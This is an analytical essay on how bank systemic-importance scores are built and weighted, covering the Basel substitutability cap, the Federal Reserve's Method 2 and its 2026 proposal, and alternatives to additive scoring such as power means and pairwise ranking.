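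Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights were often a poor guide to each variable's influence. They also looked for stated weights that would produce the intended influence, but in many cases the correlations meant that no set of weights could do so. Basel's problem is thus common, and on this definition of influence a regulator may not be able to fix it by adjusting the weights.

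### The cap on substitutability

The Basel Committee itself found a version of this problem in three years of banks' data. It said that substitutability had more impact than intended, and it capped that category's score at 500 points. The category's 20 percent weight set the value of a point, and the formula applied that value exactly, so the Committee must also have had in mind some limit on how far one category should drive a bank's total. It did not publish that limit or explain why 500 points was the right level.

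The cap does not change other banks' scores, because supervisors calculate market shares from the uncapped totals. It affected four banks in the end-2014 data.

| Bank | Score without cap | Score with cap | Surcharge without cap | Surcharge with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 629 | 495 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Citigroup | 495 | 427 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 225 | 151 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
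| State Street | 168 | 148 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Benoit and colleagues estimate that the cap reduced required capital by €12.1 billion for JPMorgan and €5.0 billion for Citigroup. The combined €17.1 billion is 6.6 percent of all the surcharges on the list. With the previous year's data, the cap also lowered Deutsche Bank's surcharge, and the total reduction was €25.6 billion. These amounts are based on the Basel scale, not the Federal Reserve's own rule, so they do not show how much capital JPMorgan and Citigroup actually avoided raising.

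The cap lowered both specialist custodians' scores without changing their surcharges. Bank of New York Mellon's uncapped score was only five points below the next bucket up, and the cap took 74 points off it, leaving it in the same bucket.

Benoit and colleagues also varied the cap to see how much its design mattered. When they capped the 20 highest scores in each of the five categories, banks changed buckets 30 times and total surcharges fell by almost €140 billion, more than half of the original amount. No regulator has proposed anything so drastic, but the exercise shows that surcharges can depend heavily on which categories are capped and how low the caps are. A bank that dominates a line of business therefore has good reason to lobby for a cap on it.

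Another objection is that the cap removes the surcharge's pressure on the hardest-to-replace banks to limit the services that make them hard to replace. Above 500 points for substitutability, changes in those services don't affect a bank's score. JPMorgan had 1,168 points, so it could have shed more than half of that business, or doubled it, without changing its score.

Benoit and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that banks have more reason to cut back in categories with a wide spread, because those categories carry more weight. But a bank below the cap that gives up one percentage point of market share across a category loses 20 points from its final score, whatever that category's standard deviation. The spread affects how banks rank against each other but doesn't change what a bank gains by shrinking. If banks were carefully steering their scores, one would expect them to bunch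 just below the thresholds, and Benoit and colleagues found no such bunching. That was early in the system's life, however, and the Committee has since acted against window-dressing.

In March 2017 the Committee proposed to remove the cap. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) welcomed this in a letter to the Committee but warned that removing the cap without standardising the categories would give substitutability too much influence. They wrote that some of the largest custodians might respond by shutting down some of their activities in the repo market, where firms borrow for short periods against securities. Fewer firms would then handle this business, contrary to the purpose of the rule.

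In *Rationale for Keeping the Cap on the Substitutability Category*, written for The Clearing House, a banking-industry group, Covas (2017) compared American banks' scores with a measure of systemic risk based on market prices. Substitutability explained that measure less well without the cap, and he concluded that the cap made the overall score more accurate. This is plausible if the harm from a bank's failure does not keep rising in proportion to its market share. But only a few American banks have scores high enough for the cap to matter, so the result depends on very few cases, and some of the industry's largest firms benefit from the conclusion. The comparison also assumes that share prices reflect the disruption clients would suffer if their custodian closed.

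The Committee kept the cap. In its July 2018 revision, it promised that the next review would examine other methods for the category "so as to allow the cap to be removed at that time". The law firm Davis Polk understood the cap to be temporary, to be revisited in 2021. The revision also moved half of underwriting's weight to trading volume, but this did little about the cause of the problem because underwriting had the smallest spread of the three original indicators. Its standard deviation was 177 points, against 193 for payments and 283 for custody.

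The cap has remained in place beyond that timetable. Risk.net's *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* describes the review as stalled and reports that JPMorgan has benefited from the cap for ten consecutive years. Another Risk.net analysis, *Substitutability cap keeps JP Morgan out of top G-Sib bucket*, reports that the bank's uncapped score reached its highest level on record. The consultation that the Basel Committee opened in October 2026 gives it another opportunity to decide what to do about the cap.

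### Whether a wide spread is an error

Benoit and colleagues call the influence of spread a bias, but whether it is one depends on what the 20 percent weight means. If it means that each category should account for a fifth of the differences between banks' scores, the Basel score does not achieve this. If it means that losing a one-point share of one activity is as harmful as losing a one-point share of another, the formula works as it should, and a category with a wide spread has more influence because banks really do differ more in it.

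In custody, the obvious test case, one bank held more than a sixth of the sample's business, while the median bank held about a seventh of one percent. This gap reflects how hard the largest custodian would be to replace, not measurement noise, and a score of systemic importance should include it.

Standardisation came into use for quantities whose units mean little. A mark of 70 may represent quite different achievements in two examinations, and dividing by the standard deviation is a reasonable way to make the marks comparable. The same is true of the test scores and grades that Dawes combined in his work on equal weights. A market share, by contrast, has a natural meaning, and its spread is informative because it reflects how concentrated the market is. A tenth of the custody market does not necessarily matter as much as a tenth of all exposures, but that is a judgement about harm, and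 the standard deviation contains no information about it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can even lower the largest bank's score when the market becomes more concentrated. For example, if four banks have market shares of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, the standard deviation is 3.5 and the largest bank's standardised score is 30 ÷ 3.5, or about 8.5. If that bank takes 10 percentage points of the market from the smallest, the shares become 40, 25, 25 and 10. The standard deviation triples to 10.6, and the largest bank's score falls to 3.8. The bank has grown by a third and become harder to replace, yet its score has fallen by more than half. The order of the banks is unchanged, but surcharges depend on fixed thresholds as well as on order. Subtracting the average first would prevent the fall, but the largest bank would then score 1.4 both before and after it grew.

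Standardised scores also depend heavily on which banks are in the sample. Capping four of the 106 banks cut substitutability's standard deviation by a third. If those four actually shrank their custody and payments business by that much, the standard deviation would fall equally, and the other 102 banks' standardised substitutability scores would rise by almost half. The existing method has a milder version of this weakness, because a bank's market share can rise when its rivals shrink.

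Exchange rates also move the scores. Benoit and colleagues calculated that JPMorgan reduced its indicators significantly in dollar terms between 2014 and 2015, but that the dollar's rise against the euro cancelled out the entire reduction. They proposed converting every year's data at the same exchange rates and updating those rates periodically. A later version of their study with 119 banks, *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring*, reports that the adjusted scores mostly reflect a bank's own indicators and not exchange rates or other banks' actions.

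A regulator could also fix the standard deviations at one year's values. The scores would then be steadier, and a bank's score would no longer fall when it took over more of a market. But dividing a category by a fixed number is the same as changing its stated weight. With the end-2014 standard deviations and no cap, the standardised score ranks banks exactly as the plain Basel formula would with weights of 25.1 percent for size, 26.1 for interconnectedness, 13.7 for substitutability, 16.5 for complexity and 18.6 for cross-jurisdictional activity. A regulator that adopted those weights would have to explain why a given share of custody, payments and underwriting should count for little more than half as much as the same share of total exposures.

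## How the United States changed the weights

American banks calculate two systemic-importance scores, one of which gives no weight to custody, payments or underwriting. That score currently determines the surcharge for all eight American G-SIBs.

### Two scores, one surcharge

The Federal Reserve adopted its rule in 2015. Method 1 follows the Basel formula, and a bank that reaches the cut-off must calculate a second score under Method 2. Each score leads to a surcharge, and the bank must meet the higher one. Method 2 surcharges are on average about twice as high as Method 1 surcharges.

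Method 2 keeps size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-jurisdictional activity, but replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from financial firms and other large lenders, who are quicker to withdraw their money than ordinary depositors. The crisis of 2007–09 showed why this funding matters, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise both methods. When lenders refuse to renew their loans, the bank has to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices. Other firms that own similar assets then record losses and face demands for more collateral, so they sell too.

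That is a good reason to add funding to the score, but it does not explain why substitutability had to be removed. The Federal Reserve could have used six categories, and its 2026 proposal describes the replacement but gives no reason for it. Method 1 does count substitutability, but under the proposed definitions five of the eight banks would be at the cap, so extra custody or payments business would not raise their scores in that category.

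There is also some doubt about what the funding indicator measures. Its purpose is to capture a bank's susceptibility to funding stress and runs, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a commentary by the trade group for the largest American banks. Susceptibility to runs affects how likely a bank is to fail, which systemic importance is supposed to leave out. Forced selling, on the other hand, is damage to others. Method 2 currently uses a ratio:

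funding score = 350 × (weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets)

The weighting depends on the source of the money and how soon the bank must repay it. A ratio is a natural way to measure how much a bank depends on such funding, but it poorly measures how much the bank might have to sell, because a small bank and a large one can have the same ratio.

### Fixed coefficients

For the other four categories, Method 2 multiplies each dollar amount by a fixed coefficient. The Federal Reserve set the coefficients with a formula equivalent to

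coefficient = 20,000 × indicator weight ÷ average global total for 2012 and 2013

Method 2's formula uses 20,000 where the Basel formula uses 10,000, which doubles the points, as the Financial Services Forum notes. Method 2 keeps Basel's indicator weights, but they are hard to recognise in the coefficients. Level 3 assets have the same 6.67 percent weight as trading and available-for-sale securities. Yet a bank currently gets about 1.61 points for each $1 billion of Level 3 assets and 0.30 points for each $1 billion of the securities, because the world's banks held far fewer Level 3 assets.

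Fixed coefficients make a bank's score depend only on its own business, so the bank can plan its capital more easily. But the score also rises with inflation and economic growth. According to the Federal Reserve, the eight banks' combined Method 2 scores rose by 18 percent from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, while their Method 1 scores fell by 3 percent.

### The March 2026 proposal

The Federal Reserve proposes to divide the coefficients for the four shared categories by 1.2, which cuts them by about 17 percent. A bank with total exposures of $4 trillion would get 147 points for size instead of 177. The factor comes from a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the growth of the two scores since 2019. The Federal Reserve infers from this gap that some of the rise in Method 2 scores reflects changes in the economy rather than greater systemic risk.

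This treats Method 1 as the standard for judging Method 2, but Method 1 scores are relative, so they do not rise when all large banks grow together. The American banks' assets grew faster after 2020 than their earlier trend. Some of that growth may have made their failure more dangerous, and a comparison with equally fast-growing banks abroad cannot show how much.

From then on, the coefficients would follow nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the country's output at current prices:

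new coefficient = starting coefficient ÷ (average GDP of the latest three years ÷ average GDP of the three years before the rule took effect)

A bank whose business grew as fast as this average would keep the same score. If average GDP fell, the divisor would stay the same, so a recession would not raise capital requirements. The proposal thus bases the initial cut on a comparison with other banks and later cuts on the growth of the American economy.

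For funding, the Federal Reserve would stop dividing a bank's weighted short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets and instead give the bank 0.23003 points for every $1 billion of that funding. At present, a bank can lower its funding score by acquiring more risk-weighted assets, even if it borrows as much as before. A bank with $300 billion of weighted short-term wholesale funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 105, but if those assets grow to $1.2 trillion, it scores 87.5. Under the new formula, it would score 69 in both cases.

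The change would lower the funding score for banks with less than about $1.52 trillion of risk-weighted assets and raise it for banks with more. The drop would be steep for banks with small balance sheets. A bank with $60 billion of short-term wholesale funding and $150 billion of risk-weighted assets would go from 140 points to 14. This fits the aim of measuring damage, since $60 billion of funding can force only a limited amount of asset sales, but it also removes most of the penalty for a fragile way of borrowing.

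The Federal Reserve would also replace most year-end figures with averages over the year. Banks would average daily values for items they can easily adjust, such as derivatives, and monthly values for others, such as Level 3 assets. Some American G-SIBs shrink their derivatives at the end of the year, and the Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise Method 2 scores by about 2 percent. It estimates that wider definitions, such as counting derivatives as cross-border activity, would add about 1 percent. Method 1 would also include trading volume, which the Basel version added in 2018.

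Finally, the surcharge would rise in smaller steps. Method 2 now adds half a percentage point for every 100 points of score, and the proposal would add a tenth of a percentage point for every 20. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that moves from 329 to 330 points now needs $5 billion more capital, but would need only $1 billion more under the proposal. Benoit and colleagues found no bunching below the Basel thresholds in the early data, but the Federal Reserve reports that Method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. Smaller steps would give banks less reason to keep their scores just below a threshold.

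### What "20 percent" means here

The coefficient of 0.23003 looks oddly precise because the Federal Reserve worked backwards to it. It wanted funding to supply 20 percent of all the Method 2 points of the eight banks, using data for the end of 2024. Funding makes up a fifth of the total if it equals a quarter of everything else, so

funding coefficient = 0.25 × (the eight banks' combined points from the other four categories) ÷ (their combined funding)

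The 20 percent is therefore funding's share of the summed scores on one date. It is not the coefficient applied to a bank's funding, nor is it funding's effective weight, meaning its share of the variation between banks. Under the Basel formula, a category's stated weight equals its share of the points across the whole sample, apart from the cap, because every category's scores add up to 10,000. With fixed coefficients, the two can differ. The proposal also sets a share only for funding. The other four categories together supply 80 percent of the points, but not necessarily 20 percent each.

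Suppose there are only two banks, each with $500 billion of short-term funding. Bank A has 500 points from the other four categories, and Bank B has 300. The formula gives a coefficient of 0.25 × 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.20 points per $1 billion, so each bank gets 100 points for funding. Bank A then replaces $200 billion of its short-term funding with long-term debt.

| | Points per $1 billion of funding | Bank A's score | Bank B's score | Funding's share of summed scores | Funding's effective weight |
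|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.20 | 600 | 400 | 20% | 0% |
| After Bank A cuts its funding | 0.20 | 560 | 400 | 16.7% | −25% |
| If the regulator restores the 20% share | 0.25 | 575 | 425 | 20% | −33% |

At first, funding supplies a fifth of the points but none of the difference between the banks' scores, because the banks have equal amounts of it. After Bank A's change, funding has a negative effective weight. It narrows the gap because the bank with the higher score without funding has less of it.

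The last row shows the effect of keeping the share at 20 percent. Bank B's score rises by 25 points although it has changed nothing, and Bank A's score falls by only 25 points instead of 40. Scores would again depend on what other banks do, which fixed coefficients were meant to prevent. The proposal avoids this by setting the coefficient once and letting the share change. Indexing to GDP does not affect the share, because it divides all ten coefficients by the same number.

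Funding's actual share of Method 2 points has changed little so far, from 30.7 percent at the end of 2016 to 28.9 percent at the end of 2024. In 2015, too, the Federal Reserve had aimed for 20 percent, and it attributes the error partly to the limited data it had at the time.

### The effect on surcharges

The initial cut also lowers the funding score, because the new coefficient sets funding at a quarter of the other four categories combined. If the eight banks' combined score today is set to 100, about 71 points come from the four shared categories and 29 from funding. Dividing 71 by 1.2 leaves 59, and a quarter of 59 is about 15, so the new total would be 74. Averaging and the wider definitions add back a few points, and the Federal Reserve estimates that the total would fall by 22 percent.

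Banks' scores would fall by an average of 29 percent. This is more than the percentage fall in the total score, so banks with lower scores would tend to see larger percentage reductions. Method 1 would limit the benefit for two of the eight banks, because their surcharge under it would then be higher than under Method 2.

The Federal Reserve compared the proposal with three other ways of updating the coefficients. All three include the same changes to funding, averaging and bands.

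| Update to the coefficients | Change in total Method 2 scores | Average change in surcharge, percentage points | Change in total surcharges in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal: divide by 1.2 | −22% | −0.4 | −10% |
| Adjust for consumer prices since 2015 | −30% | −0.6 | −18% |
| Repeat the 2015 calculation with recent global totals | −17% | −0.3 | −2.4% |
| Divide by 1.4, based on the growth of a "reference bank" | −33% | −0.7 | −22% |

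The proposal's 10 percent reduction amounts to $23 billion of capital. Repeating the 2015 calculation with new data would be the most literal way to update the coefficients, and it would reduce surcharges by only about a quarter as much. The Federal Reserve prefers its own method because it considers it simpler and more directly aimed at the gap between the two scores. Simplicity is a weak reason, since the Federal Reserve already publishes new global totals every year for Method 1. All four options in the table aim for the same 20 percent share for funding, but their effects on required capital differ by a factor of nine. Required capital therefore depends heavily on a choice that has little to do with the relative importance of the categories.

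Lower surcharges could allow the banks to lend more and provide more services. They could also make the banks less able to absorb losses and increase the chance of a government rescue. The Federal Reserve acknowledges both effects and concludes that the benefits justify the costs, but does not estimate either in dollars.

### The dispute over the proposal

The Federal Reserve invited comments until 18 June 2026. The banks would benefit because they would need less capital for the same business. Supporters asked for a final rule before the end of the year and for surcharges to stay at or below their January 2026 levels until January 2029, even if a bank's score rose.

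Taxpayers and the banks' customers and creditors have the opposite interest, since they would bear much of the cost of a failure. Critics of lower surcharges objected that regulators were also proposing other cuts to capital requirements at the same time. Some of these critics still strongly supported removing risk-weighted assets from the funding formula, and accepted indexing the coefficients to GDP if this lowered them by no more than about 2 percent a year. They argued that without a limit, surcharges would fall during booms, when risks build up.

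That objection is only partly right. Under the proposed index, a bank's score falls only if its business grows more slowly than the three-year average of GDP. In a credit boom, banks usually grow faster than the economy, so their scores would still rise, though by less than they do now.

The proposed limit would matter more in ordinary years. Suppose nominal GDP and a bank's business both grow by 5 percent a year for ten years. With full indexing, the bank's score stays the same. With indexing capped at 2 percent a year, it rises by about 34 percent. That rise is a flaw if a bank that keeps pace with the economy does not become more dangerous as both grow. The Federal Reserve assumes it does not, because it regards systemic risk as relative to the size of the economy. A larger economy can absorb a larger loss, but that does not make it easier to wind up a larger bank or find buyers for its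 assets in a panic.

The changes would take effect two calendar quarters after the Federal Reserve adopts a final rule, and the 2015 method applies until then.

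## Adding the categories up, and the alternatives to addition

The Basel Committee and the Federal Reserve use different categories and scales, but both add the results. Addition allows a low value in one category to offset a high value in another, an effect called compensation. A bank with a large share of the world's custody business and little else can therefore get the same score as a bank with a modest share of everything. Both then face the same surcharge percentage, although their failures might do very different kinds and amounts of damage.

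### Weights as rates of exchange

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) showed that the weights in a score that adds up weighted values do not measure importance, although most people read them that way. For example, giving total exposures a weight of 20 percent and custody 6.67 percent does not make total exposures three times as important. The OECD's Handbook, for which Munda later supplied the material on aggregation, makes the same point.

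To prove it, they worked out how much one indicator, r, must rise to make up for a fall of one unit in another, j:

rise needed in r = (∂I/∂xⱼ) ÷ (∂I/∂xᵣ)

Here I is the final score, and ∂I/∂xⱼ is the amount the score gains when indicator j rises by one unit and nothing else changes. In a weighted sum that gain is the weight wⱼ, so the rate of exchange between indicators j and r is wⱼ ÷ wᵣ.

A bank's Basel score stays the same if its share of total exposures falls by one percentage point and its share of assets under custody rises by three, as long as it stays below the cap on substitutability. With the sample totals in the Committee's worked example, those changes equal €800 billion of exposures and €3,000 billion of clients' securities, so one euro of exposures counts as much as €3.75 in custody. If the world's custody business doubled and exposures stayed the same, one euro of exposures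 would count as much as €7.50 in custody, without anyone changing the weights or reassessing the importance of custody.

Unlike the weights in a sum, the opinion that custody matters less than size does not depend on the units or on how much custody business other banks have. Munda and Nardo give the example of an index that trades protected species against national income. If income is measured per head instead of in total, the ratio of the two weights must change by a factor of about three to keep the same trade-off, even after normalisation.

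They describe only one method of choosing weights for a sum as consistent with what the weights do. Experts compare whole cases, as in conjoint analysis, but adjust one value until two cases seem equally bad. Four such comparisons, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 100 percent, determine the weights of all five categories. Choosing equal weights means judging that a one-point increase in any category always offsets a one-point decrease in any other. The method is demanding because it needs exact scores and experts who can judge how bad a hypothetical failure would be, which is probably why so many people ask how important each category is instead.

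The Federal Reserve's fixed coefficients at least make the relative weights of indicators visible. Bankers and critics can see and dispute that a dollar of Level 3 assets counts as much as about five dollars of trading and available-for-sale securities.

### What addition assumes

A weighted sum measures harm correctly only if harm rises in proportion to each indicator and no category amplifies the harm from another. The first condition implies that a bank going from 1 to 2 percent of the custody market adds as much harm as one going from 20 to 21 percent. The second implies that an extra point on the size score adds as much harm at a bank with few connections as at one that owes money to many others.

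In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) present some evidence against proportionality. They simulated losses in invented banking systems and measured each system's risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2 percent of outcomes. They then divided that risk among the banks with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each bank the average amount of risk it adds to the groups it could join. For example, if one of three banks has a risk of 4 alone, adds 6 on average to one other bank and adds 5 to the other two together, its share is the average of those numbers, 5.

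In one system, 3 big banks and 25 small ones had the same probability of default and the same exposure to a common shock. Each big bank was about 5.6 times as large as a small one but accounted for about 18 times as much risk. In another system, the largest of 10 banks was about 5 times the size of the smallest and nearly 10 times as important. Big banks account for a disproportionate share of the worst outcomes because a very large loss rarely happens without them.

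These simulations cover only the losses of a failed bank's creditors. They omit the harm to clients who cannot access their securities or make payments, so they provide evidence about size but little about the rest of the Basel score.

Basel's surcharge also partly corrects the problem. If a bank doubles all its business and its score rises from 200 to 400, its surcharge rises from 1 to 2 percent of risk-weighted assets, which have also doubled, so it needs four times as much extra capital. But because the surcharge depends on the total score, the charge for size cannot rise faster than the charge for complexity, which a regulator would want if only size had this effect.

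The case against treating the categories as independent goes back to *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), the IMF, BIS and FSB report from which the Committee took three of its five categories. The report describes size as "much more significant when there are connections to other institutions". According to the report, a lack of substitutes is a greater concern when a bank provides a service in large volumes, and complexity is difficult to regard as a criterion on its own unless the institution is also large or highly connected. The Committee turned these ideas into a formula in which a given amount of complexity adds the same number of points whatever the bank's size or connections.

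The 2009 report rests on a survey of authorities and experience of the crisis, so this is informed opinion, not an estimate. Research at the time had similar findings on size. Zhou (2010), in *Are Banks Too Big to Fail*, found in both a theoretical model and data that size is not a good proxy for systemic importance. Tarashev and colleagues found that when all banks became more exposed to the same shock, large banks' contribution to total risk rose more than small banks' did.

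The simplest way to allow for such an effect is to add a product:

harm = (size + interconnectedness) ÷ 2 + k × size × interconnectedness

Suppose a bank's score is the average of its points for size and interconnectedness, plus k times the product of the two. A bank with 400 points in each category and a bank with 700 for size and 100 for interconnectedness both average 400. If k is 0.001, the first scores 560 and the second 470. That value of k is invented, and too few global banks have failed for anyone to estimate a real one.

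Outside banking, such interactions are sometimes measurable. The Handbook cites laboratory experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. An index that added up the four pollutants would understate the damage where they occur together.

### The power mean

Addition is one member of a family of formulas, the power means, which differ in how much compensation they allow:

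score = (w₁x₁ʳ + w₂x₂ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

The x's are the category scores, the w's are weights that add up to 1, and the regulator chooses r. With r = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean. With r = 2, it squares the scores, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives the quadratic mean. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for five equally weighted categories is the fifth root of the product of their scores. As r grows without limit, the result approaches the largest score.

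The table applies these formulas, with equal weights, to three invented banks that tie at 100 under addition.

| Formula | r | One category at 500, four at 0 | One category at 300, four at 50 | All five at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | approaches 0 | 0 | 72 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 224 | 141 | 100 |
| Maximum | grows without limit | 500 | 300 | 100 |

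The balanced bank scores 100 under every formula. The more uneven a bank's category scores are, the more its overall score depends on r, and the overall score never falls as r rises. *The perfect composite index does not exist* (Mazziotta, 2024), a presentation from Italy's statistical institute, gives an example with five scores between 50 and 120. Their geometric mean is 86.1, their arithmetic mean 90 and their quadratic mean 93.3.

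Weights remain rates of exchange for these formulas, but except under addition the rate depends on the bank. One point in category i offsets

(wᵢ ÷ wⱼ) × (xᵢ ÷ xⱼ)^(r − 1)

points in category j. Take a bank with 400 points for size and 100 for complexity, and equal weights. Under addition, one point of size offsets one point of complexity. Under the quadratic mean, it offsets four, because the formula gives most influence to whatever is already high. Under the geometric mean, it offsets only a quarter of a point, because the low category has the most influence. With the maximum, if size is the bank's highest category, no change in complexity matters until it overtakes size.

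### Imbalance in a development index and in a risk score

The geometric mean suits a score that measures something good. The Handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators with a country that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its weak indicators by a point, its geometric mean rises by 19 percent. A one-point gain on any indicator raises the second country's by only 4 percent. Scoring countries this way therefore gives governments a reason to work on their worst problems.

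In a risk score, where high numbers are bad, a geometric mean can hide a firm that is dangerous in one respect. A bank that dominated custody and did nothing else would score zero. The cheapest way for a bank to escape a surcharge would be to close a business that was already too small to matter. Suppose a bank has 300 points in four categories and 10 in the fifth, which gives a geometric mean of 152. If it cuts the fifth category from 10 points to 5, which is a twentieth of one percent of the market, its score falls to 132. Under addition, the same cut would lower its score by one point.

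Mazziotta's own index shows how the direction of the correction depends on the subject. It starts with the average of the standardised indicators and adjusts for imbalance:

index = average ± (standard deviation)² ÷ average

The standard deviation here is the spread among one country's own indicators. The analyst subtracts the adjustment when measuring something desirable, such as development, and adds it when measuring something harmful, such as poverty. In Mazziotta's example, one case scores 100 on all three indicators and another scores 93, 100 and 107. The uneven case scores 99.7 if the index measures development and 100.3 if it measures poverty. A systemic-importance score resembles the poverty index, so a regulator that wants imbalance to count at all has a case for an r above 1.

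The Spanish bank Santander, for example, gets nearly half of its score of 208 from cross-jurisdictional activity. If its points for interconnectedness and substitutability are split evenly between the two categories, its geometric mean is about 172 and its quadratic mean about 254. With today's thresholds, the quadratic mean would put the bank in bucket 2 instead of bucket 1 and raise its surcharge from 1 to 1.5 percent. However, a regulator would have to reset the thresholds, because the quadratic mean raises the score of every bank whose category scores are not all equal. The change would then shift surcharges from banks with balanced scores to banks with uneven ones.

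The quadratic mean raises the score of a bank that stands out in one category, which is roughly the opposite of what the cap on substitutability does. A regulator that wanted both would need to explain why exceptional dominance of payments should earn less than a proportional share of points while exceptional activity abroad should earn more.

The maximum goes furthest in emphasizing high scores, because it counts only a bank's highest category. It fits the view that dominance of one critical service is enough to make a failure disastrous, but a bank with 500 points in all five categories would score no higher than one with 500 points in custody alone. An error in a single category could also decide the result. A 100-point error changes an average of five categories by 20 points, but it can change the maximum by the full 100.

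A larger r also conflicts with the argument about large, well-connected banks. If size makes interconnectedness more dangerous, an extra point on either should count for more when the other is high. A power mean behaves this way only when r is below 1. When r is above 1, the extra point counts for less. The two objections to addition therefore require different values of r, below 1 if the danger comes from a combination of categories and above 1 if one category can create it alone.

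A regulator could use different values of r at different steps. It could take the geometric mean of size and interconnectedness, whose combination matters, and then take the larger of that result and the substitutability score. This would be closer to the reasoning in the 2009 report than any single power mean, but the regulator would have more choices to justify and banks would have more to lobby over.

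### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from addition to a geometric mean took place in 2010. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head, each on a normalised scale. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two versions:

old index = (life expectancy + schooling + income) ÷ 3

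new index = (life expectancy × schooling × income)^(1/3)

The UNDP adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index to end perfect substitutability, under which a fixed gain in income could always make up for a given loss of life expectancy. Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) confirm in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* that the UNDP has used the geometric mean since.

The most prominent critic was Martin Ravallion, then head of a research group at the World Bank. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he objected that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not notice. The formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

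Two invented countries show how this happens. The poor one scores 0.6 for life expectancy and 0.3 for each of the other components, and the rich one scores 0.9 for all three. Under the old formula, raising the life expectancy score by 0.01 adds 0.0033 to either country's index. Under the new one, it still adds 0.0033 in the rich country but only 0.0021 in the poor one, because the formula multiplies life expectancy by the other two components. If the poor country's life expectancy score fell by 0.03, its income score would have to rise by 0.03 to offset the loss under the old formula, but by only about 0.016 under the new one.

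According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the value of a year of life in poor countries already looked low under the old index, and the 2010 changes lowered it further. This is an awkward result for a reform meant to stop income from making up so easily for other failings.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index for the UNDP, arguing that it was wrong even to calculate such trade-offs. In his reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that Rodríguez also considered the old index deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion is right, because anyone who chooses a formula for its trade-offs has accepted that they matter and must accept questions about their size.

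Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI from a family of indices that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, accepts that this family has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The paper identifies the mathematical conditions that cause each problem and builds an index without them.

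A bank regulator that dropped addition would face the same questions. With a geometric mean, an extra point of custody would raise the score of a bank that was large in everything else more than that of a small bank with the same custody business. That may be right if custody is more dangerous when combined with size. But the regulator would have to defend it as a view about harm, and calculate the new rates of exchange between categories for a range of banks before adopting the formula.

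### Ranking by pairwise comparison

Munda and Nardo draw the stricter conclusion from their proof that people who intend their weights to measure importance should rank cases by pairwise comparison instead of adding scores. For each pair of banks, the regulator adds up the weights of the categories in which the first bank scores higher, plus half the weight of any category in which they tie. The bank with more than half the total weight wins the comparison. The size of its lead in a category makes no difference, so a large lead in one category cannot compensate for small deficits in several others.

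Here are three invented banks with equal weights and no cap.

| Bank | Size | Cross-jurisdictional activity | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 260 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 170 |

Addition ranks the banks A, B, C. In pairwise comparison, B and C each beat A in four of the five categories, and B beats C in four. The ranking becomes B, C, A, so A comes last even though it is by far the hardest to replace. The pairwise ranking would be the same if A's substitutability score were 201 instead of 900.

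With this method, the weights do represent importance, because each category contributes its full weight to whichever bank is ahead. Changing an indicator's units doesn't affect the result, so the indicators need no normalisation. The regulator can also mix numbers with grades, such as the A to E scale that the IMF, BIS and FSB suggested for judging size, substitutability and interconnectedness. The Handbook adds that no dimension should have more than half of the total weight, because that dimension would then decide every comparison alone.

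But the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a regulator uses only three categories, again with equal weights.

| Bank | Size | Interconnectedness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| E | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| F | 100 | 300 | 200 |

D beats E on size and interconnectedness, E beats F on size and complexity, and F beats D on interconnectedness and complexity, so no bank beats both of the others. The Handbook's usual solution is to consider every possible ranking, add up the weights that support the order it gives each pair, and choose the ranking with the most support. With equal weights, three rankings tie. Giving size 40 percent and the other two categories 30 percent each would break the tie in favour of D, E, F, so the whole order could depend on giving size modestly more weight.

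Checking every ranking also takes a lot of computing. Ten banks can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and the 29 banks on the current list in about 9 × 10³⁰, so a regulator would need an algorithm that finds the best ranking without checking them all.

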